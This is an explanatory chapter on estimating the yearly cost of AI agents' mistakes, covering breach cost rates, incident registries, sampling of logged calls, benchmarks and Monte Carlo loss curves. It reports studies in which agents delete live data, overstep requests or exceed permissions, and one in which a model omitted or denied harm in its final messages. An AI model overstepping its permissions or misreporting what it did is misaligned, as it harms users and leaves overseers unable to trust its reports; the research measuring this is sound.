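When a wrong call exposes personal data, a common shortcut is to multiply the number of records by a fixed price. FAIR Institute's *Drawing FAIR™ Conclusions from Cyentia’s Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS)* gives the best-known rate as $150 a record, from the Ponemon Institute, which produces the breach survey with IBM. The method needs only a record count, but its accuracy is poor.

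Large breaches cost less per record than small ones. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports two estimates of how cost grows with the number of records. Jacobs (2014), using Ponemon's data on moderate breaches, found that cost rises with the number of records to the power of 0.76. Romanosky (2016), whose data included larger breaches, found a power of 0.3. If a breach exposes ten times as many records, its cost rises by a factor of about 5.8 under Jacobs's estimate and about 2 under Romanosky's, compared with 10 under a fixed rate per record.

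*Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) compares Jacobs's formula with reported costs for two sizes of breach. The table adds a fixed rate of $148, Ponemon's average for 2018.

| Records exposed | At $148 a record | Jacobs's formula | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $148 million | About $79 million | About $39 million |
| 50 million | $7.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $350 million |

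At 50 million records, the fixed rate gives an estimate about 21 times the reported cost, and Jacobs's formula gives one about four times the reported cost. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both, since Ponemon's average and Jacobs's formula were based on breaches of up to 100,000 records. The reported costs come from a survey of only 11 firms.

In *Exaggeration per record*, the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies security losses, tested the average more fairly by applying it only to breaches of the size that Ponemon's survey covers. Even for those breaches, the estimate had about a 74% chance of being wrong by 100% or more, and about a 37% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten.

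Fixed costs explain some of the error for small breaches. *The True Cost of a Data Breach*, from ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, quotes a regression on Ponemon's 2013 data that puts the loss at $2.33 million plus $107 a record. By this formula, a breach of 1,000 records costs about $2,437 a record and one of 100,000 costs about $130 a record. ISACA also criticises Ponemon's small samples and extrapolation of costs, and these weaknesses also affect the regression.

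The average is also a poor guide for a team pricing an agent's mistakes, because most of the costly breaches behind such figures are attacks. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), the median loss by 2024 was $6,900 for accidental disclosure and insider misuse, compared with $1.3 million for system intrusions. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong person is much closer to the first group, though a tenth of the losses in that group exceeded $1.6 million. Cyentia suspects that disclosure laws have brought many trivial cases into the public record, which would pull the group's median down.

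The number of records can still help the team estimate how likely a loss of a given size is. Help Net Security's *Over 60% of the Fortune 1000 had at least one public breach* reports Cyentia's estimate that a breach of 1,000 records has a 6% chance of costing more than $10 million. The fixed rate of $148 per record gives $148,000 for the same breach, which doesn't show the chance of a much larger loss.

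### Losses that customers bear

An estimate of severity counts only the company's financial losses. The Open Group's analysis standard explicitly defines secondary loss as what outsiders' reactions cost the company, excluding the harm to the outsiders themselves. If customers are harmed but never complain, sue or leave, the estimate includes nothing for that harm.

That omission can be larger than everything the company pays. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, used six waves of a US government survey, with 41,091 victims of identity theft, to estimate what a theft costs the victim in money, lost time and health care. They then estimated how many extra thefts followed three very large breaches and compared the cost of those thefts with each company's settlement. Even their low estimate was five times the settlement for Heartland Payment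 Systems, breached in 2009, and 16 times for Target, breached in 2013. The result for Equifax, breached in 2017, is less clear, because the settlement was capped at $700 million and the estimates range from $263.8 million to $1.72 billion.

The estimate is weakest where it links breaches to thefts. Victims rarely know which breach exposed their data, so the researchers infer the connection from a rise in thefts over the months after a breach, and they had to interpolate between survey waves. They also leave out other harms, such as the higher prices customers pay when companies spend more on security. The multiples are rough, but they are large enough that settlements clearly don't measure the harm.

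A team can record customers' losses on a separate line. Suppose the outage in the deletion example costs 200 customers three hours each, valued at an invented $40 an hour. They lose $24,000 and receive $15,000 in credits, which leaves $9,000 uncompensated. The company's $89,000 loss already includes the credits, so adding the full $24,000 would count $15,000 twice. The combined loss is $98,000. The company's management should decide whether a blocking rule protects customers from the uncompensated $9,000, and they can see that amount if it is recorded separately.

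### Ranges and the people who estimate them

A single figure is especially misleading when a few losses are enormous. Cyentia Institute analysed publicly reported security losses from 2015 to 2024 and found a median of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million, about 23 times the median. One loss in twenty exceeded $32 million. Expected loss requires the mean, so an estimator who supplies the most likely value instead will usually set it too low. Cyentia's figures are also conservative, because public records often miss indirect costs.

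Analysts following The Open Group's analysis standard estimate a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. The range should be wide enough to contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of the value falling below the range and a 5% chance of it falling above, but narrow enough to support a decision. In the standard's example, a range of 10 to 300 feet for the wingspan of a Boeing 787 is almost certainly right but too wide to help someone building a hangar.

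In the deletion example, the engineers might estimate that the outage would last 8 to 72 hours. With the other costs at their averages, the loss ranges from $45,000 to $173,000. If the team had ranges for the other costs too, adding up all the minimums and maximums would make the total range too wide, because the costs are rarely all at their lowest or all at their highest at once. Simulation, which is used to calculate yearly losses, avoids this problem.

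These ranges often come from people's judgment, and the standard describes how to train it. The goal is calibration, which means that ranges given with 90% confidence contain the true value 90% of the time. The estimator starts with absurdly wide limits, such as one minute and one year for the length of the outage, and narrows them as long as there is a reason to. Starting wide helps the estimator avoid anchoring on a first guess.

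Estimators also split hard questions into easier ones. To estimate how many plays Shakespeare wrote, someone who knows nothing about him can guess that a playwright works for 10 to 30 years and writes one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. An estimate of an outage's length might add up the time needed to notice the deletion, find a usable backup, copy it and check the result. At PocketOS, most of the delay came before the restoration began.

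In the last exercise, which The Open Group takes from the writer Douglas Hubbard, the estimator chooses between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 if a spinning wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An estimator who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it. When the two bets seem equally good, the estimator is 90% confident. The trainer can then test each end separately, checking that the estimator is 95% confident the true value is above the low end and 95% confident it is below the high end.

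An engineer can be indifferent between the bets and still be badly wrong about the outage, because the wheel measures only confidence. To check accuracy, the team needs a record of the engineer's past estimates. If the engineer writes down a 90% range for the restoration time before each of twenty practice backup restorations, about eighteen of the actual times should fall inside the ranges. If only twelve do, the team should widen that engineer's ranges before using them to set a rule.

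## Estimating how often bad calls happen

A severity estimate gives the cost of one bad call. To work out what bad calls cost over a year, a team also has to estimate how often they happen. Public incident records are little help with this.

### Why incident lists give no rate

Suppose a list contains 80 harmful errors. The rate of harm is one call in 1,000 if the agents involved made 80,000 calls, but one in 100 million if they made 8 billion. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because companies rarely publish how many calls their agents make without incident.

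For this reason, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) decline to estimate a failure rate in *The Agent Incident Registry*, although they compiled their list carefully. They searched 17 kinds of source, required a quotation as evidence for each event and merged duplicate reports, which left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those events did real harm to someone.

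Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved harm. The records include 242 security flaws and demonstrations, mostly from researchers, only three of which did harm. The other 94 are attacks and accidents in real use, 78 of which did harm. The 24% therefore depends mainly on how much the researchers published, and it is not the chance that an agent's error does harm. Leaving out the website that supplied the most records raises the share to 31%.

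The registry could also mislead a team that is deciding on approval steps. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and in 8% of those about agents that need a person's approval. But the approval records are all flaws and demonstrations except for two from real use, and harm occurred in both of those.

The registry doesn't help with severity either. Kumar and colleagues left financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources gave enough information, and they could not determine for any record what access the agent's tools had. They also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

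Cyera, a data security company, has published a larger count with less explanation. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and identified 344 verified cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records first and the researchers then reviewed the results by hand, but they don't say how often they overruled the model. They also don't explain why their three categories, with 59, 22 and 137 incidents, total 218 instead of 188.

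Some of the cases may be duplicates or may not be losses at all. Three are bills of exactly $47,000, the unverified figure that circulates in retellings of GetOnStack's essay. In another, Claude Code transferred 1,446 USDT between two wallets that belonged to the same user.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would raise the count even if agents were becoming more reliable. For example, if companies make ten times as many calls and the error rate halves, the number of errors rises fivefold.

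Each list also misses incidents that others contain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public databases. One database had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. The researchers also checked a random sample of 280 records that their own search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in their study.

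### Surveys of companies

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, has surveyed companies' IT and security staff. The table compares the surveys behind its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). A company that sells security for AI agents paid for each survey and helped write the questions, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

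| | Survey for Zenity | Survey for Token Security |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September and November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Responses | 445 | 418 |
| Incidents in the past year | 47% had a security incident "involving an AI agent" | 65% had an "AI agent-related" incident |
| Other results | 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions | 35% reported financial losses |

The Cloud Security Alliance's later article *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) explains that the 53% said agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", while 8% said they never do. Zenity's chief executive calls such violations routine for nine in ten organisations, apparently by counting everyone who did not answer "never". An agent that exceeds its permissions may only have read a file it did not need, so the answers are of little use for estimating losses.

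"Related" is also a loose word, because it covers incidents in which the agent made no error, such as a thief stealing an agent's password. *AI Agent Incidents*, by Kiteworks, another security company, repeats the 65% figure but describes the incidents as "caused by AI agents". The difference between 47% and 65%, only a few months apart, probably comes more from differences in the questions and respondents than from any change in the agents.

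Many respondents may also have been unable to tell which actions an agent had taken. In a survey for a third security company, Aembit, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

Even accurate answers would not give a rate per call, because each company counts once whether it has one agent or 5,000, and whether it had one incident or fifty.

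### Checking a sample of logged calls

A company's own logs, unlike the public lists, include the calls that went right. To estimate the rate of bad calls, the team samples executed calls at random, and a reviewer compares each one with the original request and with what happened afterwards. The agent needs its own login, or the log will mix its calls with those of staff.

The sample of calls has to be random because alerts detect only some errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents with verifiable sources and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them. People discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or users' complaints.

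A team can still check a larger share of large payments if it adjusts its estimate for the uneven sampling. If reviewers check every payment above $10,000 and a random one in twenty of the rest, each error they find among the smaller payments represents about twenty errors.

Often the reviewers will find no errors at all, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If each call independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* calls are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 calls, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001:

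(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a team checks 3,000 calls and finds no errors, it can rule out error rates above about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate a sample of that size would contain an error at least 95% of the time. A rate of about 1 in 1,000 remains possible. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing three by the number of calls checked. The limit is 1 in 100 after 300 clean calls and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean calls is 1 in 800.

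For a busy agent, a rate well below that limit still means errors. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 independent calls is 63%:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At 1 in 1,000, which the clean sample of 3,000 did not exclude, the same 10,000 calls would contain about ten errors.

Checking 30,000 calls by hand is expensive, so researchers are looking for indirect methods. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes one for fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose. In one test, the method's estimates were within a factor of three of the reference rate for 30 of 35 target failures. The researchers had observed each of the 35 at least five times, so the method's accuracy for rarer failures is less certain.

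### The payment agent's error rate

In the invented payment example, the agent makes 10,000 payments a month. The accounts department matches every payment to its invoice for two months and finds that 10 of the 20,000 were wrong and lost money. The rate is 1 in 2,000, which means 5 wrong payments a month and 60 a year.

Ten errors is a small number to base a rate on. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for the true rate is about 5 to 18 errors per 20,000 payments, or roughly 30 to 110 wrong payments a year. A sample of 3,000 payments would have been much less informative, because at a true rate of 1 in 2,000 it would have a 22% chance of containing no errors.

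### Near misses and the database agent

A near miss is a wrong call that is stopped before it does damage, for example because the agent lacks a permission or the payment system refuses the call. Near misses are usually more common than losses, so a team can count them when losses are rare.

Suppose the log shows that the database agent mistakenly tries to delete the live database about four times a year. Its credentials normally cover only the test copy, but the engineers estimate that one time in twenty, someone has left it with broader access.

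4 × 1/20 = 0.2 bad deletions a year

That is one bad deletion every five years. The one-in-twenty figure is the weak part of the estimate because it rests on the engineers' judgement. If the true figure is one in ten, the company should expect a bad deletion every two and a half years.

Counting the deletions themselves would take far too long. If they happen once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 18%, and the chance of none in five years is 37%. By the rule of three, the company would need 15 years without a deletion to rule out a rate higher than one in five years at 95% confidence. One year without a deletion rules out only rates above three a year.

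The near misses should come from an automatic log, because voluntary reports would again leave the total unknown. Kumar and colleagues point to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports of aviation safety problems. NASA states that these reports cannot show how often the problems occur. Near misses by agents seldom become public. Of the registry's 92 records of failures without an attacker, 87 involved real harm.

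### Tests on harmless tasks

Tests let a team observe errors without waiting for them to happen at work. The benchmark by Qu and colleagues, which includes the folder with the only copy of the production passwords, has 500 harmless tasks, each containing traps, or chances to overstep the request. The researchers ran four coding agents, with six models between them, about 7,500 times in total. A program compared the files before and after each run, checked the record of the agent's actions and counted the run as overeager if the agent had triggered any trap.

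The rate averaged 10.8% across all combinations of agent and model, but it varied widely with the software around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 27.7% in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. A team therefore can't assume that a model's rate in one program will hold in another.

Other results are a reason to be cautious about single figures. Removing the statement of consent had a 17-point effect in 76 paired scenarios, but a 2.6-point effect on the full benchmark, where the researchers also varied other features of the tasks. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the program had missed no overeager runs, but that about a quarter of the runs it had flagged were not overeager. All of those false alarms were in one category of task.

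The percentages are also, by design, much higher than an error rate for ordinary work would be. The researchers kept a task only if a scripted reckless agent triggered more traps in it than a scripted cautious one did. They also counted runs rather than individual calls, and a single run can contain many calls.

### Replayed incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) draws its hazards from reported incidents. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find reports, check them against the most detailed source and rebuild the incidents offline with synthetic data. For nearly every rebuilt incident, the system also makes a control with the same task but without the hazard blamed in the report.

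In the replay of the Replit deletion, a user asks the agent to fix a bug. The application's tests recreate a table in the live database, so if the agent runs them to check its fix, it deletes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same command does no harm.

The researchers built 108 replications from 253 reported incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek attempted each replication, normally three times. Each model caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of its runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. A program checked for the harm in the final state of files, accounts and sent mail, because the agents' reports were unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, so a team that counts errors from its agents' summaries will count too few.

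In 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five models did any harm in the main experiment. The true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20% after zero harmful runs out of 15, or 11% after zero out of 30, by a formula that gives results close to the rule of three. The replications are also simulations, most of them in one simple agent program, and the researchers had to fill in details missing from the reports.

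In their catalogue, 62 of the 72 incidents that did harm in real use (86%) had no attacker. The agent had typically missed something ordinary, such as a shared database. Halamish and Tokarev put the share without an attacker at 55%, so the split depends on who compiles the list. Either way, a company that tests only for attacks would miss a large part of the harm.

A test with a planted hazard measures how often an agent goes wrong once it meets that hazard. To turn the result into a rate, the team also has to know how often the hazard occurs in its own work:

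error rate = share of calls with the hazard × error rate when the hazard is present

Suppose one invoice in 500 comes from a supplier whose name resembles another's, and the payment agent picks the wrong supplier in a quarter of tests with such names. The estimated error rate is then 1/500 × 1/4, or 1 in 2,000 invoices. These figures are invented to match the rate from the log. With real data, a test-based estimate much lower than the log's rate would suggest that the tests leave out some cause of errors in real use.

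### Errors that share a cause

The calculations for 3,000 and 10,000 calls assume that errors are independent, but errors often share a cause, such as a wrong bank account stored for a supplier.

Replayed incidents suggest that models often repeat a harmful choice when they face the same situation again. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 harmful runs, returned to the step where the harm began and let the same model choose again five times. They classed only 14 of the runs as rare slips. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models explained 2%.

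The researchers also ran ten of the replications three times each in both Codex CLI and Claude Code. Both products caused harm in all three runs of one replication and in no runs of the other nine. Each product therefore caused harm in 10% of its runs overall, but its rate in any single replication was either 0% or 100%.

When errors share a cause, they come in bunches, but their average number stays the same. Suppose the rate is 1 in 10,000 and errors always arrive in batches of ten. A month of 10,000 calls still contains one error on average, but the chance of any error that month is about 10%, compared with 63% if errors were independent, and a month with any errors has at least ten. A team that watches such an agent for half a year may well see no errors and conclude that the agent is safer than it is.

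A clean sample is also weaker evidence when errors share causes. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 payments to 100 suppliers and find no errors. If the most likely error is a wrong stored account, they have effectively checked only 100 accounts, and by the rule of three, up to 3% of all stored accounts could still be wrong. They would learn more by spreading the same 3,000 checks over more suppliers.

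Published ranges may be too narrow for the same reason, because Qu and colleagues treat their runs as independent. In the 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code with one model overstepped in 21.1% of runs, with a 95% range of 13.4% to 31.5%. A repeat with a different random seed gave 6.6%, well below that range. Results on the full 500 tasks were steadier. Three repeats with another model gave 12.8%, 11.4% and 12.4%.

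### When the model changes

An error rate describes one version of an agent. If the model, its instructions, its permissions or the program around it changes, the agent may stop making the old errors and start making others, so the old count becomes doubtful evidence of the new rate.

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, after their main experiment. It caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63. It caused no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had. The comparison excludes the other 45 replications, 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a setup error, so the model's harm rate on all 108 is unknown.

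A team can rerun its tests before it switches versions. The researchers put the cost of a full rerun of their replications at $0.54 to $47, depending on the model. After the switch, reviewers should check more calls than usual, because new evidence builds up slowly. Even if the first 300 payments are all correct, the team can rule out only error rates above 1 in 100, twenty times the payment agent's old rate.

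In the meantime, the team can keep the old data but give it less weight. If it counts the 20,000 old payments as 2,000, with one error instead of ten, the estimate stays at 1 in 2,000, but the next 2,000 payments count as much as all the old ones. The team has to judge how much to reduce the weight, and should reduce it more if the new version behaves differently in the tests.

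## Turning frequency and severity into a yearly loss figure

A first yearly figure takes one multiplication. The invented payment agent makes 60 wrong payments a year, which cost $900 each on average:

60 × $900 = $54,000

The invented database agent makes 0.2 bad deletions a year, at an average of $89,000:

0.2 × $89,000 = $17,800

The $900 figure is based on an average wrong payment of $2,000. The team should calculate that average from the wrong payments alone, because errors may be more common in unusual invoices. If the wrong payments average $5,000, each one costs $1,800 (0.3 × $5,000 + $300) and the yearly loss doubles to $108,000.

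### What the average hides

The $17,800 yearly loss from deleted databases is an average over many years, and no single year will cost the company that amount. In about 82% of years the database agent deletes nothing important and the loss is zero. In about 16% it makes one bad deletion, and in just under 2% it makes two or more. If the company sets aside $17,800, it can cover only a fifth of the cost of one deletion.

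The payment agent's yearly loss is far more predictable. If its errors are independent, then in nine years out of ten it will make between 48 and 73 wrong payments and lose roughly $43,000 to $66,000. The finance department can budget for that as an ordinary running cost.

That range reflects only chance variation from year to year, and the team's uncertainty about the error rate is a bigger problem. The ten errors in the accounts department's sample are consistent with a true rate of 30 to 110 errors a year, which puts the average yearly loss between $27,000 and $99,000. Checking more payments would narrow this second range but wouldn't reduce the chance variation.

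### Simulating thousands of years

Monte Carlo simulation replaces the single multiplication with thousands of imaginary years. Security Decision Science's *Monte Carlo Primer* describes the usual version for security losses, in which a computer draws a number of events for the year, draws a loss for each event and adds them up. For the database agent, one imaginary year works like this:

1. The computer draws the number of bad deletions from a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each count when independent events happen at a steady average rate. With an average of 0.2, it usually draws zero.
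2. For each deletion, it draws the length of the outage. The engineers' 90% range was 8 to 72 hours. A lognormal distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high, fits that range with a median of 24 hours and an average of 30.
3. It decides whether staff have to reconstruct data, which has a 20% chance and costs $50,000.
4. It adds the outage at $2,000 an hour, the $4,000 of engineers' time and the $15,000 of credits.

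A year with one deletion, a 41-hour outage and no reconstruction costs $4,000 + $82,000 + $15,000 = $101,000. The computer records the total and simulates another year. After thousands of simulated years, it calculates the share with losses above each amount. A graph of those shares is called a loss exceedance curve. The table gives points on the curves for the two invented agents, assuming every wrong payment costs exactly $900.

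| Chance of losing more than | Payment agent | Database agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Almost 100% | 18% | Almost 100% |
| $50,000 | 71% | 15% | 77% |
| $100,000 | Almost 0% | 7% | 16% |
| $150,000 | Almost 0% | 3% | 7% |
| $200,000 | Almost 0% | 1% | 3% |

The curve shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed a given amount. It can also be used to set a reserve. If the company accepts a 1 in 20 chance that a year's deletions will cost more than its reserve, the database agent needs a reserve of a little under $120,000. The payment agent loses three times as much on average, but almost all the chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year comes from the database agent.

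Analysts also describe the tail by the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which they call conditional value at risk (CVaR). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses both CVaR and the ordinary average to price agents' losses. For the database agent, the average loss in the worst 5% of years is about $170,000, nearly ten times the average across all years.

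Estimating the far end of the curve takes many runs. Security Decision Science suggests 10,000 for the middle of the curve and 50,000 to 100,000 for losses that only one year in twenty exceeds. Zscaler's *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation*, the documentation for a commercial risk product, gives 1,000. In 1,000 simulated years, the database agent would lose more than $200,000 in about 11, and a rerun could easily produce 6 or 17. More runs reduce only this noise. They would not correct an error in the engineers' estimate that the agent has excessive permissions one time in twenty.

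If the team is unsure of the error rate, the simulation can draw the rate from a range before drawing the number of errors. It can also model errors that share a cause. If the payment agent's errors came in batches of ten at the same average rate, the chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year would rise from almost nothing to about 2%.

A shared cause can also affect every agent at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, warns of unusually large losses because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the market for companies' access to models. Xu and colleagues show why running more agents doesn't average this risk away. Suppose a faulty model update has a 2% chance of happening in a year, and it raises the average loss per agent from $10,000 to $200,000 (invented figures). The average over all years is $13,800 per agent. However many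 agents the company runs, the standard deviation of its loss per agent never falls below

√(0.02 × 0.98) × $190,000 ≈ $26,600

### Separating failure from harm

The calculation so far has two factors. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* uses three:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Expected loss is P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]. P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm when the system runs at automation level A, from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah (2026) prove a general version in a few lines in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. If only failures can cause harm, the product of the first two factors is the probability of harm, and multiplying it by the average severity gives the expected loss.

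A, which reflects how automated the agent is, depends on the worst of three scores: who makes the decision, how easily a person can override it, and how fast anyone would detect a failure. An agent that asks for approval can therefore still count as highly automated if nobody would notice its errors for a month.

The database agent's figures already have this form. It mistakenly tries to delete the live database four times a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each deletion costs $89,000. The team can halve the yearly loss by halving the mistaken attempts, probably with a better model or clearer instructions, or by halving the time the agent has excessive permissions. The payment agent's 60 errors a year don't show where to intervene, because the accounts department counted only payments that had already gone out.

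FAIR similarly splits frequency into the number of threatening events and the chance that each one causes a loss, known as vulnerability. The new formula also ties that chance to the level of automation, so a team can compare an agent that acts alone with the same agent under supervision.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with an invented lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and a harmful failure costs $50,000.

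| | Highly automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that become harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful failures a month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss a month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Review costs $100,000 a month and saves $1,050,000, for a net gain of $950,000. But the saving depends entirely on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. The example also applies that rate to every application, although people review only approvals above $10,000.

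The formula also assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. This may not hold for agents, and Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that a firm that trusts its automation may test less. Severity can change as well, because an unsupervised agent may build on its own mistake for many steps before anyone notices.

They also conclude that companies with highly automated systems should move money from improving the model to improving oversight. That doesn't follow from the multiplication, since halving either probability halves the loss. The conclusion also assumes that oversight is cheap to improve where there is little of it, which seems plausible but would need evidence on costs.

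Their use of Knight Capital's trading failure is less convincing. They take a loss of $440 million (the SEC's figure is higher), assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure becomes harm, and solve for P(F), which comes to 0.98 for each software release. A single loss isn't enough to calculate this probability, because the formula describes the average loss over all releases, including the ones that went well. If P(F) really were 0.98, Knight could expect to lose hundreds of millions of dollars almost every time it updated its software.

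There is some data on the middle factor. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* analyses 203 financial incidents from the public AI Incident Database and finds that failures of highly automated systems were 5.76 times as likely to cause harm as failures of supervised ones. The 95% range is wide, from 1.53 to 8.37. The analysis identified automation by keywords, and a public database misses most of the failures that someone caught in time. It is believable that failures of highly automated systems are more likely to cause harm, but the multiple is too uncertain for a company to use in its own calculation.

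### A published example that doesn't add up

FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* contains one of the few published loss calculations for an agent, but it omits the middle factor. The hypothetical agent scans 500 suppliers a day for security weaknesses and emails them its findings. The danger is an email that reads like a legal threat or blackmail. The example assumes that 0.5% of scans go wrong and that each bad email costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. The calculated yearly loss is $6 million to $12 million.

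In its first multiplication, the FAIR Institute writes that 0.5% of 500 daily scans is 2.5 bad emails a week, but it is 2.5 a day, or about 910 a year if the agent works every day. The table recalculates the loss at both rates, then adds invented assumptions about how many bad emails cause any loss.

| Assumption | Losses a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 bad emails a week, all costly | 130 | $6.5 million to $32.5 million |
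| 2.5 a day, all costly | About 910 | $46 million to $228 million |
| 2.5 a day, 1 in 10 costly | About 91 | $4.6 million to $23 million |
| 2.5 a day, 1 in 100 costly | About 9 | $460,000 to $2.3 million |
| 2.5 a day, 1 in 1,000 costly | About 0.9 | $46,000 to $228,000 |

The published total doesn't match either of the first two rows. Its lower end is close to the weekly reading's, but its upper end is only about a third as high.

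Confusing days with weeks changes the result sevenfold, and the result varies fivefold across the range given for the cost of an email. The share of bad emails that lead to a loss can change it a thousandfold, and the example implicitly sets that share at 100%. Most suppliers who received a strange email would probably ignore it or ask for an explanation. Applying FAIR's separate probability for secondary losses would have exposed the omission, but the example lists settlements as primary losses.

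The error also affects the recommendation. The FAIR Institute proposes $80,000 of controls, mainly human approval of each email, and claims that they cut the yearly loss from $12 million to under $50,000, a return of nearly 150 times their cost. If only one bad email in 1,000 is costly, the controls can save at most $228,000 a year, and perhaps less than they cost. If every bad email did cost at least $50,000, the controls would have to stop about 99.9% of them to bring the yearly loss below $50,000. Human approval may still be sensible for this agent, but the example doesn't establish that.

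Other published illustrations don't calculate a yearly loss. The FAIR Institute's *Manus AI Isn't the Risk, How You Use It Is* considers an agent that changes firewall rules, which determine which network traffic gets through. It lists ways the agent could cause a loss and controls that might prevent it, but gives no figures.

### The dispute over putting risk in dollars

Defenders of such calculations would say that the email example supports them, because a reader could use the published inputs to find the slip and the missing factor, whereas a rating of "high" would have hidden both. Kovrr's *Quantifying the Risk of Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that managers can't tell from a "high risk" label whether they face a loss of $1 million or $50 million, or whether a new control has reduced it.

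Defenders also say the figures help in choosing between controls. In Security Boulevard's *Cyber Risk Quantification Too “Rosy”?* (2023), RiskLens, a company that sold FAIR software, replies to a critical article in Harvard Business Review. RiskLens describes a client that compared encryption with tighter access management and found that encryption clearly prevented more loss in dollars. In Optro's *Debunking the Myths About Cyber Risk Quantification*, panellist Candice Wold argues that a team needs numbers to know which risks its spending reduces.

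The two invented agents show how this can work with rough figures. Suppose $10,000 a year buys either a check that halves the wrong payments or a permissions review that halves the bad deletions. The payment check saves $27,000 on average and $13,500 at the low end of the error-rate range, so it is worth buying anywhere in that range. The permissions review saves $8,900, slightly less than it costs, but it would save $17,800 if the agent had excessive permissions one time in ten instead of one in twenty. Whether to buy the review therefore depends on a guess about how often the agent has excessive permissions, which the engineers could check by looking at how often the credentials have been wrong.

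Critics reply that the inputs are often too poor for this. SecurityScorecard, which sells a different way of rating security, argues in *Why the FAIR Model Can Be So Unfair* (2024) that FAIR takes a team of experts a long time and that bad inputs produce bad results. It cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner, not a count of actual failures, that half of all such projects would fail by 2025. Kovrr sells quantification but agrees that one company's own records are almost always insufficient, because serious incidents are rare, and that public records over-represent the worst cases. *Frequency modeling alone can’t validate a FAIR estimate* describes the opposite bias, in which severity estimates start too low because undetected incidents never enter the data. Both biases may be real, which makes it hard to correct for either.

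The shortage of data matters much less for the payment agent than for the database agent. The payment agent's own log will soon be better evidence than any industry average, while the database agent may go years without a bad deletion.

False precision is a separate complaint, one that FAIR's creator, Jack Jones, shares. In *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*, he tells banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy. By that standard, a range of $27,000 to $99,000 is a better estimate for the payment agent than $54,000, because it is more likely to be true. The FAIR Institute's *The Risk of Mis-Quantifying Risk* also quotes Jones's warning that inaccurate automated tools can do more harm than good if they lead to spending on the wrong control.

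Some practitioners object to dollar figures even when the estimate is careful. According to an article by ExtraHop, a network security company, former New York Stock Exchange security chief Jerry Perullo and another contributor, Curry, warn that a large sum tends to make executives panic or stop believing the analysis. Presenting a range and its assumptions may reduce the disbelief, but a board can still fixate on the largest number.

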